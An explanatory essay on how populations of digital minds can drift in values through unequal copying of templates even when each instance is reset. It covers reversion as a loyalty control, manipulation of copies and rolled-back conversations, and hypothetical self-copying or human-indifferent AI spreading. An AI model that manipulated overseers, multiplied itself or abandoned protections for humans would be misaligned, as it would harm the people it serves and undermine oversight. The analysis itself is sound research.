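# Value drift in populations of digital minds through unequal copying of templates

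## What does resetting a digital mind to its template achieve?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It may be an emulation, which is a computer model that reproduces a person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would, or an artificial intelligence of some other design. Like people, digital minds could change what they care about over time, which is called value drift. Drift can occur within a single mind as experience alters it, or across a population as minds with certain values become more common. Regularly resetting each mind to its template, a saved state, remedies drift within the mind but may not prevent drift across the population.

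*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that digital minds remain largely hypothetical. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) write that detailed emulations of the human brain may be decades away, if they ever arrive. Researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole nervous system of a nematode, a worm with 302 neurons. Bradley and Saad add that AI could speed up this research considerably.

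Unlike a human mind, a digital mind can be saved as a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can start many running copies from it. The saved state is the **template**, and each running copy is an **instance**. Two instances of one template begin with the same memories, skills and values, then diverge as different things happen to them. **Reversion** means ending an instance after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh copy of its template.

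A firm might save a template of an emulated accountant at nine o'clock on a Monday morning and start twenty instances from it each day. The instances work through the day's tax returns and leave written notes, and the firm ends all twenty in the evening. The next day's instances can read the notes, but they remember none of the work because their memories stop at nine o'clock on that Monday.

Present-day language models roughly illustrate resetting to a template, whether or not they are minds. A model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay fixed, and without an added memory each conversation starts afresh. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with something tied to the memory thread of one conversation. On this comparison, the weights are the template and the conversation is the instance.

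### Shulman's saved-state proposal

The researcher Carl Shulman gave an early account of reversion as a way to keep values stable. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could work as follows:

1. The operators save the state of an emulation. Every copy of that state starts with the same motives, loyalties and dispositions.
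2. They test copies of it. The tests include psychological examination, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software, and they continue until the operators have a clear picture of where the copies' loyalties lie.
3. They start fresh copies from the tested state and put them to work for a short period.
4. They delete those copies, with the copies' consent, before experience has had time to change their values.
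5. They start again from the same saved state.

Short working lives also make the tests in step 2 more informative. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (*AGI and Lock-in*, 2023) point out that a system which often returns to a tested state has less time to drift from it, so testers can concentrate on short stretches of experience. They need to know how the mind behaves on its first day, which they can run as often as they like, and don't have to predict how it would behave after thirty years in office.

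Shulman's paper discusses resetting first as a way to raise productivity, then as a way to secure loyalty. An employer could save an emulation when it is rested and attentive, and use a fresh copy of that state for every short job. Shulman suggests this might multiply output severalfold for tasks under about an hour. The same procedure would produce any number of workers with identical, tested motives, enough to staff an army, a civil service and a police force, perhaps with one such official for every other resident.

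Shulman acknowledges that this power could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but could equally create a permanent totalitarian state. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky takes the same view of software that resets an entire digital community whenever, for example, its ruler or dominant religion changes. Such software might entrench a dictator, or it might protect human rights indefinitely. Resetting a mind to its template preserves whatever the template contains, including any fault that the tests failed to find.

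### Which changes reversion stops

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention several causes of change in human values: ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and physical conditions such as hunger. A digital mind might not experience hunger, but copying or storage may corrupt its software.

Copying errors are the easiest of these to deal with, and reversion plays only a small part. Operators can store copies of the template in many places and compare them. The chance that random damage alters a majority of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. Reversion also removes errors that arise in a running instance when that instance ends, provided the template itself is sound.

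Ageing is also a minor problem for minds that run briefly. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects emulations to become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. He expects that within a few centuries of experienced time they could no longer compete with younger minds, but an instance that lasts a day never reaches that point.

Learning is the difficult case because it can change a mind's values even when the software works correctly. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs faithfully, but it doesn't prevent a mind from hearing an argument, processing it correctly and coming to want something else. If a mind kept its goals in a separate component, it could perhaps learn new facts without changing them, but humans do not appear to work this way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe human values as spread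 across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and say the same may be true of advanced AI. In that case, any lesson might shift the values slightly, and it would be hard to predict which ones would. Resetting the mind to its template avoids this problem because it discards what the mind has learned.

Resetting a digital mind only partly protects it against persuasion. It prevents persuasion from building up over months or years, but an instance can still change its mind during its own short run, and every fresh copy starts with the same weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to perfect a method of manipulation, then use it on the entire group. *The Artificial Self* describes a similar weakness in AI systems that let users roll back conversations. If the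 system resists, the user learns something to use against an earlier version that doesn't remember the encounter. An operator who relies on resetting would therefore also need to control who can talk to the instances and how often.

A template also becomes outdated as the world changes. One from ten years ago must learn about the intervening years before it can judge a current dispute, and that learning may itself change its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose starting several copies, presenting the evidence to each in a different order, and having them compare their conclusions. This should catch changes that depend on how the evidence is presented, but not changes that every version of the briefing produces. In the latter case, it may be unclear whether the copies have drifted or have simply understood the situation. Measures that block unwanted drift can also block moral reflection,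 which many people would want to keep.

### What reversion costs

The most obvious drawback is lost memory and skill. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, an AI person who dies in a parachuting accident and is replaced by a backup from five months earlier. The restored Shriya feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. A friend has to tell her what happened in between, and she must retake her knitting course. Such a loss is a rare misfortune for Shriya, but under reversion it would happen to every instance on schedule.

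How much resetting matters depends on the kind of work. Hanson expects emulations to make heavy use of "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by the end of it. Spurs would cost a half or a third as much as workers who continue, but they would lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Hanson still predicts that they would do most of the work, many of them on jobs lasting about an hour of experienced time.

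Resetting harms some kinds of work more than others. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 reply to Shulman, Hanson objects that a group which permits only brief copies of one central mind would innovate far less. Copies assigned to different tasks adapt in different ways, and those adaptations may be hard to merge back into a single mind. The version that performs best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who are more optimistic about stable values, concede that constantly resetting every system "isn't compatible with acting competently in the world". They would reset instances often for tasks that need little background and allow longer runs for tasks that need more, with supervision and repeated tests by systems that have changed less.

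Shulman's answer is to save a new state once an emulation has learned what a job requires, and to make the working copies from that. This recovers the skill, but the new template also includes any changes that learning made to the emulation's values, so the operators must test it again. A group that wants both competence and stability will have to replace its templates from time to time, and its values can still drift with each replacement.

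Resetting also matters for the instances themselves. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe that ordinary software practice, applied to digital minds, could produce extremely large numbers of short lives and deaths. These minds might be psychologically mature but only a short time old, and capable of living much longer. If dying young when one could have lived long is a serious deprivation, they would have a strong claim to more time or to compensation.

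Whether ending an instance counts as a death is disputed. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, whatever causes it. Someone who accepts this might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Hanson expects emulations to think in roughly this way and to see a finished spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. The survey offers limited support for reversion, because its question concerned a person's future self, whereas a deleted instance leaves behind only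 a sibling that shares its past up to the moment of saving. Shulman makes another argument that doesn't depend on Parfit's view, which is that a soldier who would die for her country might do so many times over if other copies could take up her commitments.

Bradley and Saad are less reassured. They argue that developers could easily commit wrongs, including wrongful destruction, while shaping an emulation's goals, and that developers should take this seriously whenever there is a non-negligible chance that the system has moral interests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that frequent resetting would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, but think it may be possible to design AI systems that resetting would not harm.

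Much then depends on consent, which Shulman's fourth step assumes. Hanson's reply to Shulman suggests that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they are created. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they doubt that consent is always enough. A designer might engineer a mind to agree, or an unusually compliant individual might copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want such workers.

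Stronger safeguards would restrict reversion directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) raises the possibility of giving digital people a right to leave certain conditions permanently and banning the reloading of saved copies that objected to it. A template that made such an objection would be unusable. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), language models played characters drafting a constitution for a community of AI agents. One of the clauses furthest from existing law treated a return to an earlier self as a harm that requires consent. This is weak evidence of what a digital mind would want, because the models were recombining ideas from human law, but the objection is evidently not hard to think of.

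### Why stable values matter for coexistence

The case for accepting some of these drawbacks is that digital minds could come to outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom expect this could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime, since factories can build hardware quickly and copying takes little time. Familiar political principles would then disadvantage humans. An equal basic income would have to fall towards what a digital mind needs to live on, which may be far below what a human needs to survive. Under one person, one vote, the digital majority would control taxes, transfers and property rights.

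**Human-protective norms** are the values, rules and institutions that secure the lives, property and standing of humans among more numerous digital minds. They would include human property rights and some social privilege. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could uphold these norms while giving up little. If humans kept 0.01% of all resources and digital minds took the rest, digital minds would do almost as well as if they had everything. In an economy vastly richer than today's, humans might also find this outcome at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything.

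Such a settlement is hard to sustain once one side could overturn it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and are "motivated to preserve this outcome". These minds would uphold the relevant norms and institutions, including when they designed later generations of digital minds. That last provision is essential because economic pressure could lead to more productive minds frequently replacing older ones. If the majority built indifferent successors, it would protect humans only for a while, even if it kept its own promises.

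A further question is whether it is ethical to engineer minds to hold such views. Many people would object to parents who fixed a child's convictions before birth. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has a natural default, but a programmed mind may have none, so its makers have to choose some convictions for it. They add that giving the mind a mild preference for respecting humans need not cause it inner conflict or interfere with the rest of its life.

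Shulman and Bostrom leave open how the supermajority would keep its motives over time. Reversion is one possible method, and the later *Propositions* comes close to it in suggesting that exact copies of minds committed to enforcing minority rights could make institutions extremely stable. With careful testing and short enough runs, each member of the majority might remain about as protective of humans as its template was when it was saved. But these members might not remain a majority, because reversion doesn't determine how many copies of each template run. Each time instances end, someone has to decide which templates to start next and in what numbers, and templates may compete for those places.

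## How can a population's values change when none of its members changes?

A population's average values depend on what each member cares about and on how many members of each kind there are. Reversion controls only what each member cares about, so the population's values can still shift when the proportions of each kind change.

### Changing the members or changing the mix

The biologist Richard Lewontin used this distinction to explain what was new in Darwin's theory of evolution. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) call a theory of change transformational if the whole changes because each of its elements goes through the same change. The population of stars evolves this way because every star passes through similar stages before it burns out. Lamarck, writing before Darwin, thought species did too. In his account, giraffes' necks grew longer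 because each giraffe stretched towards the treetops and passed on its longer neck. Darwin's theory is variational. Members of a species differ from the start, and some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, so the make-up of the species changes even if no individual does.

In "Darwin's Revolution", an essay published the same year in The New York Review of Books, Lewontin compares the Harvard class of 1950 with houseflies. The class grows greyer and flabbier because each of its members does. Houseflies became resistant to the insecticide DDT because it killed the sensitive flies and left those that already happened to resist it to produce the next generation.

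The philosopher Elliott Sober made the same point with a classroom in which every child can read. We could explain this by describing how each child learned, or by pointing out that the school admits only children who can read. The admission rule explains the make-up of the class, even though no child learned to read by being admitted.

According to *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation* (2016), high school students and adults often think a species adapts because individual ancestors acquired useful traits during their lives, and overlook differences in survival and reproduction. An operator of digital minds could make a similar mistake by concluding that the population's values are stable after finding that every instance matches its template.

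Sober also made a stronger claim, which philosophers still dispute. He held that selection explains why a population contains the kinds of individual it does, but never why a given individual has its traits. Helgeson (2015) sets out the reasoning in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*. If selection had favoured a different trait, this individual would never have existed, and a different one would have taken its place. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, objects that Sober's test for what counts as an explanation is too strict. Suppose a dark moth inherits its colour from dark parents, and pale moths always die before they can breed. If its parents had been pale, the moth would never have existed, so it is false that it would have been pale. By Sober's test, its parents' genes would then not explain its colour, which is absurd.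 Helgeson answers that both sides must first say what would count as the same individual in the alternative history.

Whether a change in copying can explain a digital worker's values depends on what we mean by a worker. If "the accountant in post 12" means whichever instance fills the post, a change in copying can explain why that accountant no longer cares about humans. If it means one particular instance, the template it came from is enough to explain its values. Both sides of the dispute accept that selection explains the make-up of the population, and the rest of the argument relies only on that.

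Lewontin reduced natural selection to a few conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* article: individuals must differ, the differences must be associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in the relevant respects. None of these conditions involves genes. Levins and Lewontin knew of no variational process outside living things, but digital minds would meet the conditions as soon as an operator ran two different templates and made more copies of one. Reversion to the template would even help selection, because a fresh copy keeps all the differences on which selection acts, whereas animals only partly resemble their parents.

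### How shares change from one round to the next

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a population contains N instances and one template has a share x of them, which is xN instances. If each leaves w instances in the next round on average, the template will then have xNw. Adding up all the templates gives a new total of NW, where W is the average copying rate across the population. Dividing the template's number by the total removes N and leaves the new share, x′:

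x′ = x × w ÷ W

A template's new share is its old share times its copying rate, divided by the average copying rate. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses the same rule to describe biological selection before turning to AI systems that design their own successors.

A template gains share only if its copying rate is above the average, so it can multiply and still lose share if others multiply faster. Neither the population's size nor its overall growth affects the shares. If the operators double their hardware and run twice as many copies of everything, every copying rate doubles along with the average, and the shares stay the same.

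### A worked example

In a population of 1,000 instances, 900 come from template A, which is protective, and 100 come from template B, which is indifferent to humans. The templates themselves don't change, but in each round operators replace each instance of A with one new instance and each instance of B with 1.05 on average, so 100 instances of B become 105.

The average copying rate in the first round is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.05, or 1.005, so A's share falls from 90% to 0.9 ÷ 1.005, or about 89.55%. A loss of less than half a percentage point would be easy to ignore.

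Later rounds are easier to calculate using the ratio of A to B, because the average copying rate cancels out. The ratio starts at 9 to 1 and each round divides it by 1.05, so after t rounds it is 9 ÷ 1.05^t. A and B are equal after about 45 rounds, when 1.05^t reaches 9. A falls to 10% of the population after about 90 rounds, when 1.05^t reaches 81, and to 1% after about 139 rounds, when it reaches 891.

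| Rounds completed | Instances of A | Instances of B | A's share | A's loss in the next round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 900 | 105 | 89.55% | 0.47 |
| 45 | 900 | 899 | 50% | 1.22 |
| 90 | 900 | 8,073 | 10% | 0.43 |
| 139 | 900 | 88,168 | 1% | 0.05 |

In this version the population grows, and no instance of A is replaced by an instance of B. The protective minds become a small minority because so many others are added. If the hardware could hold only 1,000 instances, the shares would change in the same way, but only about ten instances of A would remain by round 139.

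B's advantage is 5% throughout, but it shifts the shares most when both templates are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article shows the same pattern in a genetic model with fixed copying advantages, where a favoured gene that starts at 50% of the population rises to 56% in one generation, while one that starts at 90% rises only to 92%. A small early change is therefore a poor guide to what will happen later. Extending A's first loss in a straight line would put A at 50% after about 89 rounds, roughly twice as long as it actually takes.

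How fast A declines also depends heavily on the size of B's advantage. If B's copying rate were only 1% higher than A's, A would take about 221 rounds to fall to half of the population. If it were 50% higher, A would fall to half in the sixth round.

The calendar time this takes depends on the length of a round. Forty-five rounds take about six and a half weeks if operators restart the population every day, and 45 years if they restart it every year. Daily restarts would allow more than 9,000 rounds in 25 years, enough for a very small advantage to have a large effect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model with many AI generations in each human one. In one illustration, six types of AI start out equally common, and the type with the best long-run growth becomes established over 200 AI generations. The model assumes that AI behaviour adjusts to that type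 immediately, which the paper describes as an approximation whose accuracy depends on how fast selection works and how many AI generations fit into a human one.

Operators also have to measure copying rates over the same period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article mentions a case in which two variants have equal numbers of offspring but one reproduces twice as fast. Suppose instances of A and B each leave an average of 1.05 successors when they end, but B's instances run for half as long. In the time A multiplies by 1.05, B does so twice and reaches 1.1025. B's advantage over A is 5% per round, as in the example. In a growing population, a difference in how often operators reset two templates could therefore be enough to shift the balance between them.

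### The Price equation

The selection rule follows templates one at a time. To follow values directly, we can give each template a score, z, for how protective it is. In the example A scores 1 and B scores 0, but a template that protected humans only when doing so was cheap might score 0.4. The population's average score is Z. In 1970 George Price introduced a general equation for how an average of this kind changes:

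W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here ΔZ is the change in the average score from one round to the next, and W is again the average copying rate.

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between copying rate and score, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across the population. If protective templates tend to be copied at a higher rate than the rest, the covariance is positive and the average score rises. If they tend to be copied at a lower rate, it is negative and the average falls.

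The transmission term, E(w × Δz), is the population's average difference in score between each instance and the copies that replace it, with more weight given to instances with more copies. In animals, mutation is one source of such differences. In digital minds, they could come from corrupted files, or from operators saving what an instance has learned and passing it on to its successors.

Exact copying sets the transmission term to zero. The instances of a template may grow apart during a day's work, but the equation compares scores at the start of each run, and every fresh copy starts from the same place. This leaves only the selection term:

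ΔZ = Cov(w, z) ÷ W

The selection rule leads to the same result. After one round, the average score is the average of w × z across the old population, divided by W. Subtracting the old average, Z, gives a change of (average of w × z − W × Z) / W. The numerator is, by definition, the covariance of w and z.

We can use the formula to check the first round of the example. Since A scores 1 and B scores 0, the average score is A's share, 0.9. The average of w × z is also 0.9, because B contributes nothing. W × Z is 1.005 × 0.9, or 0.9045. The covariance is therefore 0.9 − 0.9045, or −0.0045, and dividing it by 1.005 gives a change of about −0.00448. A's share falls from 90% to 89.55%, as before.

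The equation also shows that reversion prevents changes in transmission that could offset selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes populations in which such a change exactly cancels the effect of selection, so the average doesn't move. In the example, this would happen in the first round if about 4.3% of B's fresh copies somehow came out protective. Minds that kept what they learned from living alongside humans might conceivably change in that direction. They might also change in the opposite direction, which is the reason for resetting them.

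The Price equation applies to more than genes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists earlier applications to vaccine escape in pathogens, changes in biodiversity and the transmission of human culture, then uses the equation to track traits that a language model's later training doesn't target. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) reports that Nowak and Highfield criticised claims that the equation applies universally, calling it a mere tautology, while Frank saw this as a strength. Both sides have a point when it comes to digital minds. The equation is true of any population by arithmetic, so we can use it without first showing that software evolves like animals. But we can't use it alone to predict whether protective templates will have higher or lower copying rates than others, because that depends on who makes the copies and why.

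### Fisher's theorem

We can also put the copying rate itself in place of the score. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely it is spread, and with exact copying the equation becomes:

ΔW = Var(w) ÷ W

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Variance is never negative, so if each template's copying rate stays fixed, the average copying rate can't fall. It rises until only the templates with the highest rate present at the start remain. In the example, the average rises from 1.005 to about 1.0052 in the first round and approaches 1.05 as B takes over.

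Fisher's theorem guarantees only that the average copying rate will rise, not that the population's values will improve. In the example, the rate rises because indifferent minds are replacing protective ones. Harris adds that the theorem fails once there is appreciable mutation, so it can't simply be applied to a population in which new templates keep arriving.

### When values stay where they are

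If a population has only one template, copying does not systematically change its values. Every instance is a copy of the same state, so selection has no variation to act on, and the average stays the same however many copies the operators run.

Equal copying rates also keep each template's share of the population constant. Reversion in its strictest form produces equal rates automatically. If operators replace each instance with exactly one copy of its own template, 900 instances of A remain 900, and 100 of B remain 100. Shares change only when operators expand or cut back some templates more than others. Unequal copying rates may also become equal as shares change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes two types that each spread when rarer than the other. Their advantages cancel at an even split, and the population stays there.

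A population's values can also hold steady while copying rates differ, provided the rates are uncorrelated with values. Suppose half of the 900 protective instances and half of the 100 indifferent ones come from fast-working templates, and operators make 5% more copies of fast workers. After one round there are 922.5 protective instances on average and 102.5 indifferent ones. Fast workers have become more common, but protective instances still make up 90% of the population.

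This balance would be easy to upset. If 400 of the 900 protective instances were fast, and 60 of the 100 indifferent ones, the same preference for speed would bring protective minds down to about 89.9%, even if the operators had never looked at values. Lewontin's essay describes two ways this happens in nature. A gene can spread because it lies on the same chromosome as another gene that selection favours, and a trait can spread as a side effect of something useful. Blood is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is red, and the colour itself presumably gave no advantage. Values could spread or disappear among digital minds for equally incidental reasons, so confirming that no one is choosing templates for their values does not establish that those values are safe.

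### How much chance can do

So far the copying rates have been averages, and real numbers of copies vary around them. Biologists call the resulting changes random drift. The usual model holds the population at N instances and fills each place in the next round by drawing a template at random, with chances that match the current shares. If a template's share is p, the probability that it will have exactly i instances in the next round is:

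N! ÷ (i! × (N − i)!) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives this formula with 2N in place of N, because most animals carry two copies of each gene. N applies here because an instance comes from only one template.

With equal copying rates, a template's expected share of the population in the next round is its current share, p. The actual share typically differs from p by about the square root of p × (1 − p) ÷ N, where N is the number of instances. For a template with 90% of the population, that is around 6.7 percentage points with 20 instances, 0.95 points with 1,000 and 0.03 points with a million.

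These changes have no direction, but they eventually leave only one template. In every round there is some chance, however small, that one template fills all the places, and without new templates the others can't come back. A template's expected share never changes, and its final share is either 100% or zero, so its probability of surviving equals its starting share. With equal copying rates, protective template A would eventually disappear in 10% of cases and B in 90%.

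Chance alone can take a very long time to leave only one template. In a population of N instances, two instances in a new round can come from different templates only if they descend from different instances in the previous round, and the probability that they descend from the same one is 1 in N. The probability that two randomly picked instances come from different templates is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round on average, and takes about N rounds to fall to 37% of its original value. Starting from a split of 90% and 10%, the average wait until one template is left is about 0.65 × N rounds, by a standard approximation. That is 13 rounds for a population of 20. For a million instances restarted daily, it is nearly 1,800 years, whereas B's 5% advantage would make it the majority within seven weeks.

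The same mathematics shows when selection outweighs luck. With equal copying rates, B has a 10% chance of taking over, whatever the size of the population. With a 5% advantage, its chance is still only about 21% in a population of 20, where it starts with two instances, but exceeds 99.99% in a population of 1,000, where it starts with 100. Those 100 starting copies protect B from bad luck. Even in an enormous population, a template that starts from a single copy with a 5% advantage disappears by chance about nine times in ten.

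Chance also makes selection harder to detect in a small population. If A fell from 90% to 89.5% in one round among 1,000 instances, chance could easily explain the drop, since random changes of nearly a point are typical at that size. After 20 rounds, selection would have reduced A to about 77%, a drop three times as large as chance alone would typically produce. With a million instances, selection would be detectable after the first round.

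Operators of digital minds could avoid random drift entirely by choosing how many instances of each template to run. An operator who wants 900 instances of A and 100 of B can start exactly that many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats random drift as present in all natural populations, where no one sets the number of offspring. Random drift would matter among digital minds if chance determined which templates were copied, for example if machines failed at random or clients picked between similar templates without caring which they got.

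Unpredictable demand is harder to avoid, because it affects all copies of a template at once. The article discusses an example by Walsh, Ariew and Matthen in which one type of organism leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold ones, while another type does the reverse. Warm and cold years are equally likely, so neither type has a lasting advantage. But starting from an even split, one warm year raises the first type's share to 60%, and seven warm years out of ten raise it to about 84%. A larger population doesn't reduce this effect, because every member experiences the same weather. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this selection or drift. For templates, it would be selection in the ordinary sense, because operators would favour particular traits, even if nobody could predict which traits they would favour next. The values that become common could then depend on a run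 of decisions by whoever pays for the copies.

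## Who or what decides which templates are copied?

Someone has to pay for the hardware that each copy needs. The payer could be an employer, an owner developing a better product, a customer, a government or the digital mind itself. These payers want different things from a copy, and much of what they want has little to do with how the copy treats humans.

### Employers

Hanson described a labour market for emulations in 1994 and developed the idea in *The Age of Em*. Shulman builds on his account. As long as an emulation can earn more than the rent on its hardware, someone can profit by starting another copy. Each new copy adds to the supply of labour and the demand for hardware, so wages fall and rents rise until they are equal. An instance then earns only its running costs, a subsistence wage. A human population takes decades to grow in response to high wages, but copies can appear as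 fast as hardware becomes available.

Shulman argues that once wages are this low, even a modest productivity advantage could let one lineage outbid the rest. The earlier example of templates A and B shows why. Suppose 1,000 machines each run one instance, 900 of A and 100 of B. Employers pay for output, so an instance of A earns $100 a day and an instance of B, which works 5% faster, earns $105. For simplicity, the number of machines and the price of work stay fixed.

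1. At first a machine rents for $20 a day. A clears $80 and B clears $85, so both are well worth running.
2. The operators of both templates use their profits to bid for more machines. There are none to spare, so the rent rises.
3. Once the operators are spending everything they earn on machines, the rent equals average earnings, which are $100.50.
4. The instances of A earn $90,000 between them, enough for about 895.5 machines. The instances of B earn $10,500, enough for about 104.5. A's share has fallen from 90% to 89.55%.
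5. As B spreads, average earnings rise towards $105 and the rent rises with them. A still earns $100, so it can afford fewer machines each day.

These are the same shares as in the first round of the earlier example, because the rent now takes the place of the average copying rate. The outcome would be the same if wages fell instead of rents rising.

Owners who care only about profit would act faster. At a rent of $100.50 a day, each instance of A loses 50 cents a day, so such an owner would shut it down. When machines rented for $20 a day, the same owner would have run both A and B. If everyone reinvested their earnings, A would decline as gradually as before, but profit-seeking owners could drop it as soon as B's backers had raised the money for enough copies.

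The argument assumes perfect competition and a template that is better at everything. If A were better at tax returns and B at contracts, both could stay in use, each for its own kind of work. The owner of a superior template might also limit the number of copies. Shulman points out that unlimited copying of an improved emulation would soon drive wages down to subsistence and earn little for whoever paid to develop it. Developers would therefore want to prevent unlicensed copying, as software companies do. Less productive templates could then survive on the work that remained.

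A market of this kind rewards output per unit of hardware. Because resetting raises output on short tasks, Shulman expects groups whose members accept deletion to dominate an unregulated market. Resetting could therefore spread because it is profitable, and whatever values the accepting templates happened to have would spread with it.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a small market among 20 AI agents. The agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. They answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and earned 100 units of currency for every answer, but they never learned the market's rules. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.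 In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote. Prompts telling agents to work in silence spread, and accuracy fell to 10%.

The two markets also kept different numbers of lineages. By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was earning more than it lost in fines, and about five of the twenty founding lineages survived. In the token market, the average agent was still writing 160 tokens for a payment of 100, and the largest lineage made up 93% of the final agents on average, compared with 32% when the researchers removed agents at random. This pattern fits the prediction of the subsistence argument, although Pilgrim and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of thin margins, and the altered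 prompts make it an imperfect model of exact copying.

### The most compliant worker

Employers may value obedience as well as output, so Bostrom and Shulman worry that copies of a single compliant mind could make up an exploited underclass.

Suppose one person in a million would work sixteen hours a day for bare running costs, never complain, and agree to be deleted every evening. Such people are too rare to staff a business of humans, so an employer has to offer terms that ordinary people will accept, but an employer of emulations needs to find only one. Copies of that person could then fill every job, and other templates would have to accept the same terms or be replaced.

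A rule requiring consent would not prevent this, because each copy would consent as sincerely as the original did. Reversion would make the arrangement last longer, because a fresh copy starts each morning as willing as the first, while human workers may come to resent bad treatment over months or years. Bostrom and Shulman want society to regulate AI reproduction so that no one creates minds whose treatment or design would prevent them from having adequately good lives.

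Instances of a compliant template would uphold human-protective norms only for as long as their employer wanted them to. If the employer decided to overturn those norms, the instances would probably help, even though humans might have found such a workforce reassuring.

### Owners, customers and governments

An owner may retire a profitable template because a better one is available. Shulman imagines training thousands or millions of copies of an emulation in different ways, testing them all, building the next template from the best performers and deleting the rest. This process selects for whatever the tests measure. Some changes might raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or alter a mind's values. Shulman thinks competition could force owners to adopt them anyway.

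Customers can reward safety if they care about it and can recognise it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use aviation as an example. Airlines publicise their safety records and investigate every accident because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Customers who wanted digital workers to respect humans could put similar pressure on the firms that supply those workers.

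That pressure would be weaker if the trait were hard to observe. Customers notice plane crashes, but they might not learn a template's attitude to human property rights until a crisis. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a firm can also succeed by manipulating its customers. If digital minds come to outnumber humans, many customers may be digital minds with no particular interest in how a supplier's workers treat humans.

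Governments and political groups may want copies for their loyalty. Bostrom and Shulman point out that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Otherwise a party could win elections by running many copies of the cheapest mind that qualified as a citizen and always voted for the party, even if that mind were useless at any other job.

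Rivalry between states could undermine rules on copying. Shulman suggests that an emulation economy might double within weeks, so a country that allowed unlimited copying could quickly gain an overwhelming economic and military lead. Other countries might abandon their restrictions to keep up, or come under that country's influence.

Shulman also considers two powers that can each destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who value their individual lives would regard such a loss as a disaster. A state populated by copies that accept deletion could treat it as routine and restore its numbers on new hardware built with the spoils of war. Competition between states might therefore favour populations willing to take such risks, whatever their employers or customers would have preferred.

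### Minds that pay for their own copies

A digital mind that controls its own income could spend it on copies of itself. Selection would then favor templates that are thrifty and want to multiply. Suppose two templates each earn $105 a day and pay $100 in rent. If one spends the remaining $5 on copies and the other gives it to charity, the first grows by 5% a round and the second doesn't grow. This is the same advantage B had over A, even though these two templates are equally good at their jobs.

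Welfare payments could further favor the templates most eager to copy themselves. If every new mind received a basic income larger than its running costs, copying would be profitable, and those templates would collect most of the money. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require regulating reproduction in the short run, whereas human populations grow too slowly for the problem to be urgent. They expect that without regulation, the values of existing governments and electorates would be replaced by whatever reproduces best in the very short run.

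Digital minds might also design new templates instead of copying their own. Harris models a process in which traits spread according to how successfully earlier AI systems design and propagate their descendants. These systems deliberately choose how their successors will differ from them, whereas mutations in DNA are random.

### Domestication

All of these processes meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but it is less clear that they are dangerous in the way evolution in the wild can be. Boudry and Friederich examined this question in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems.

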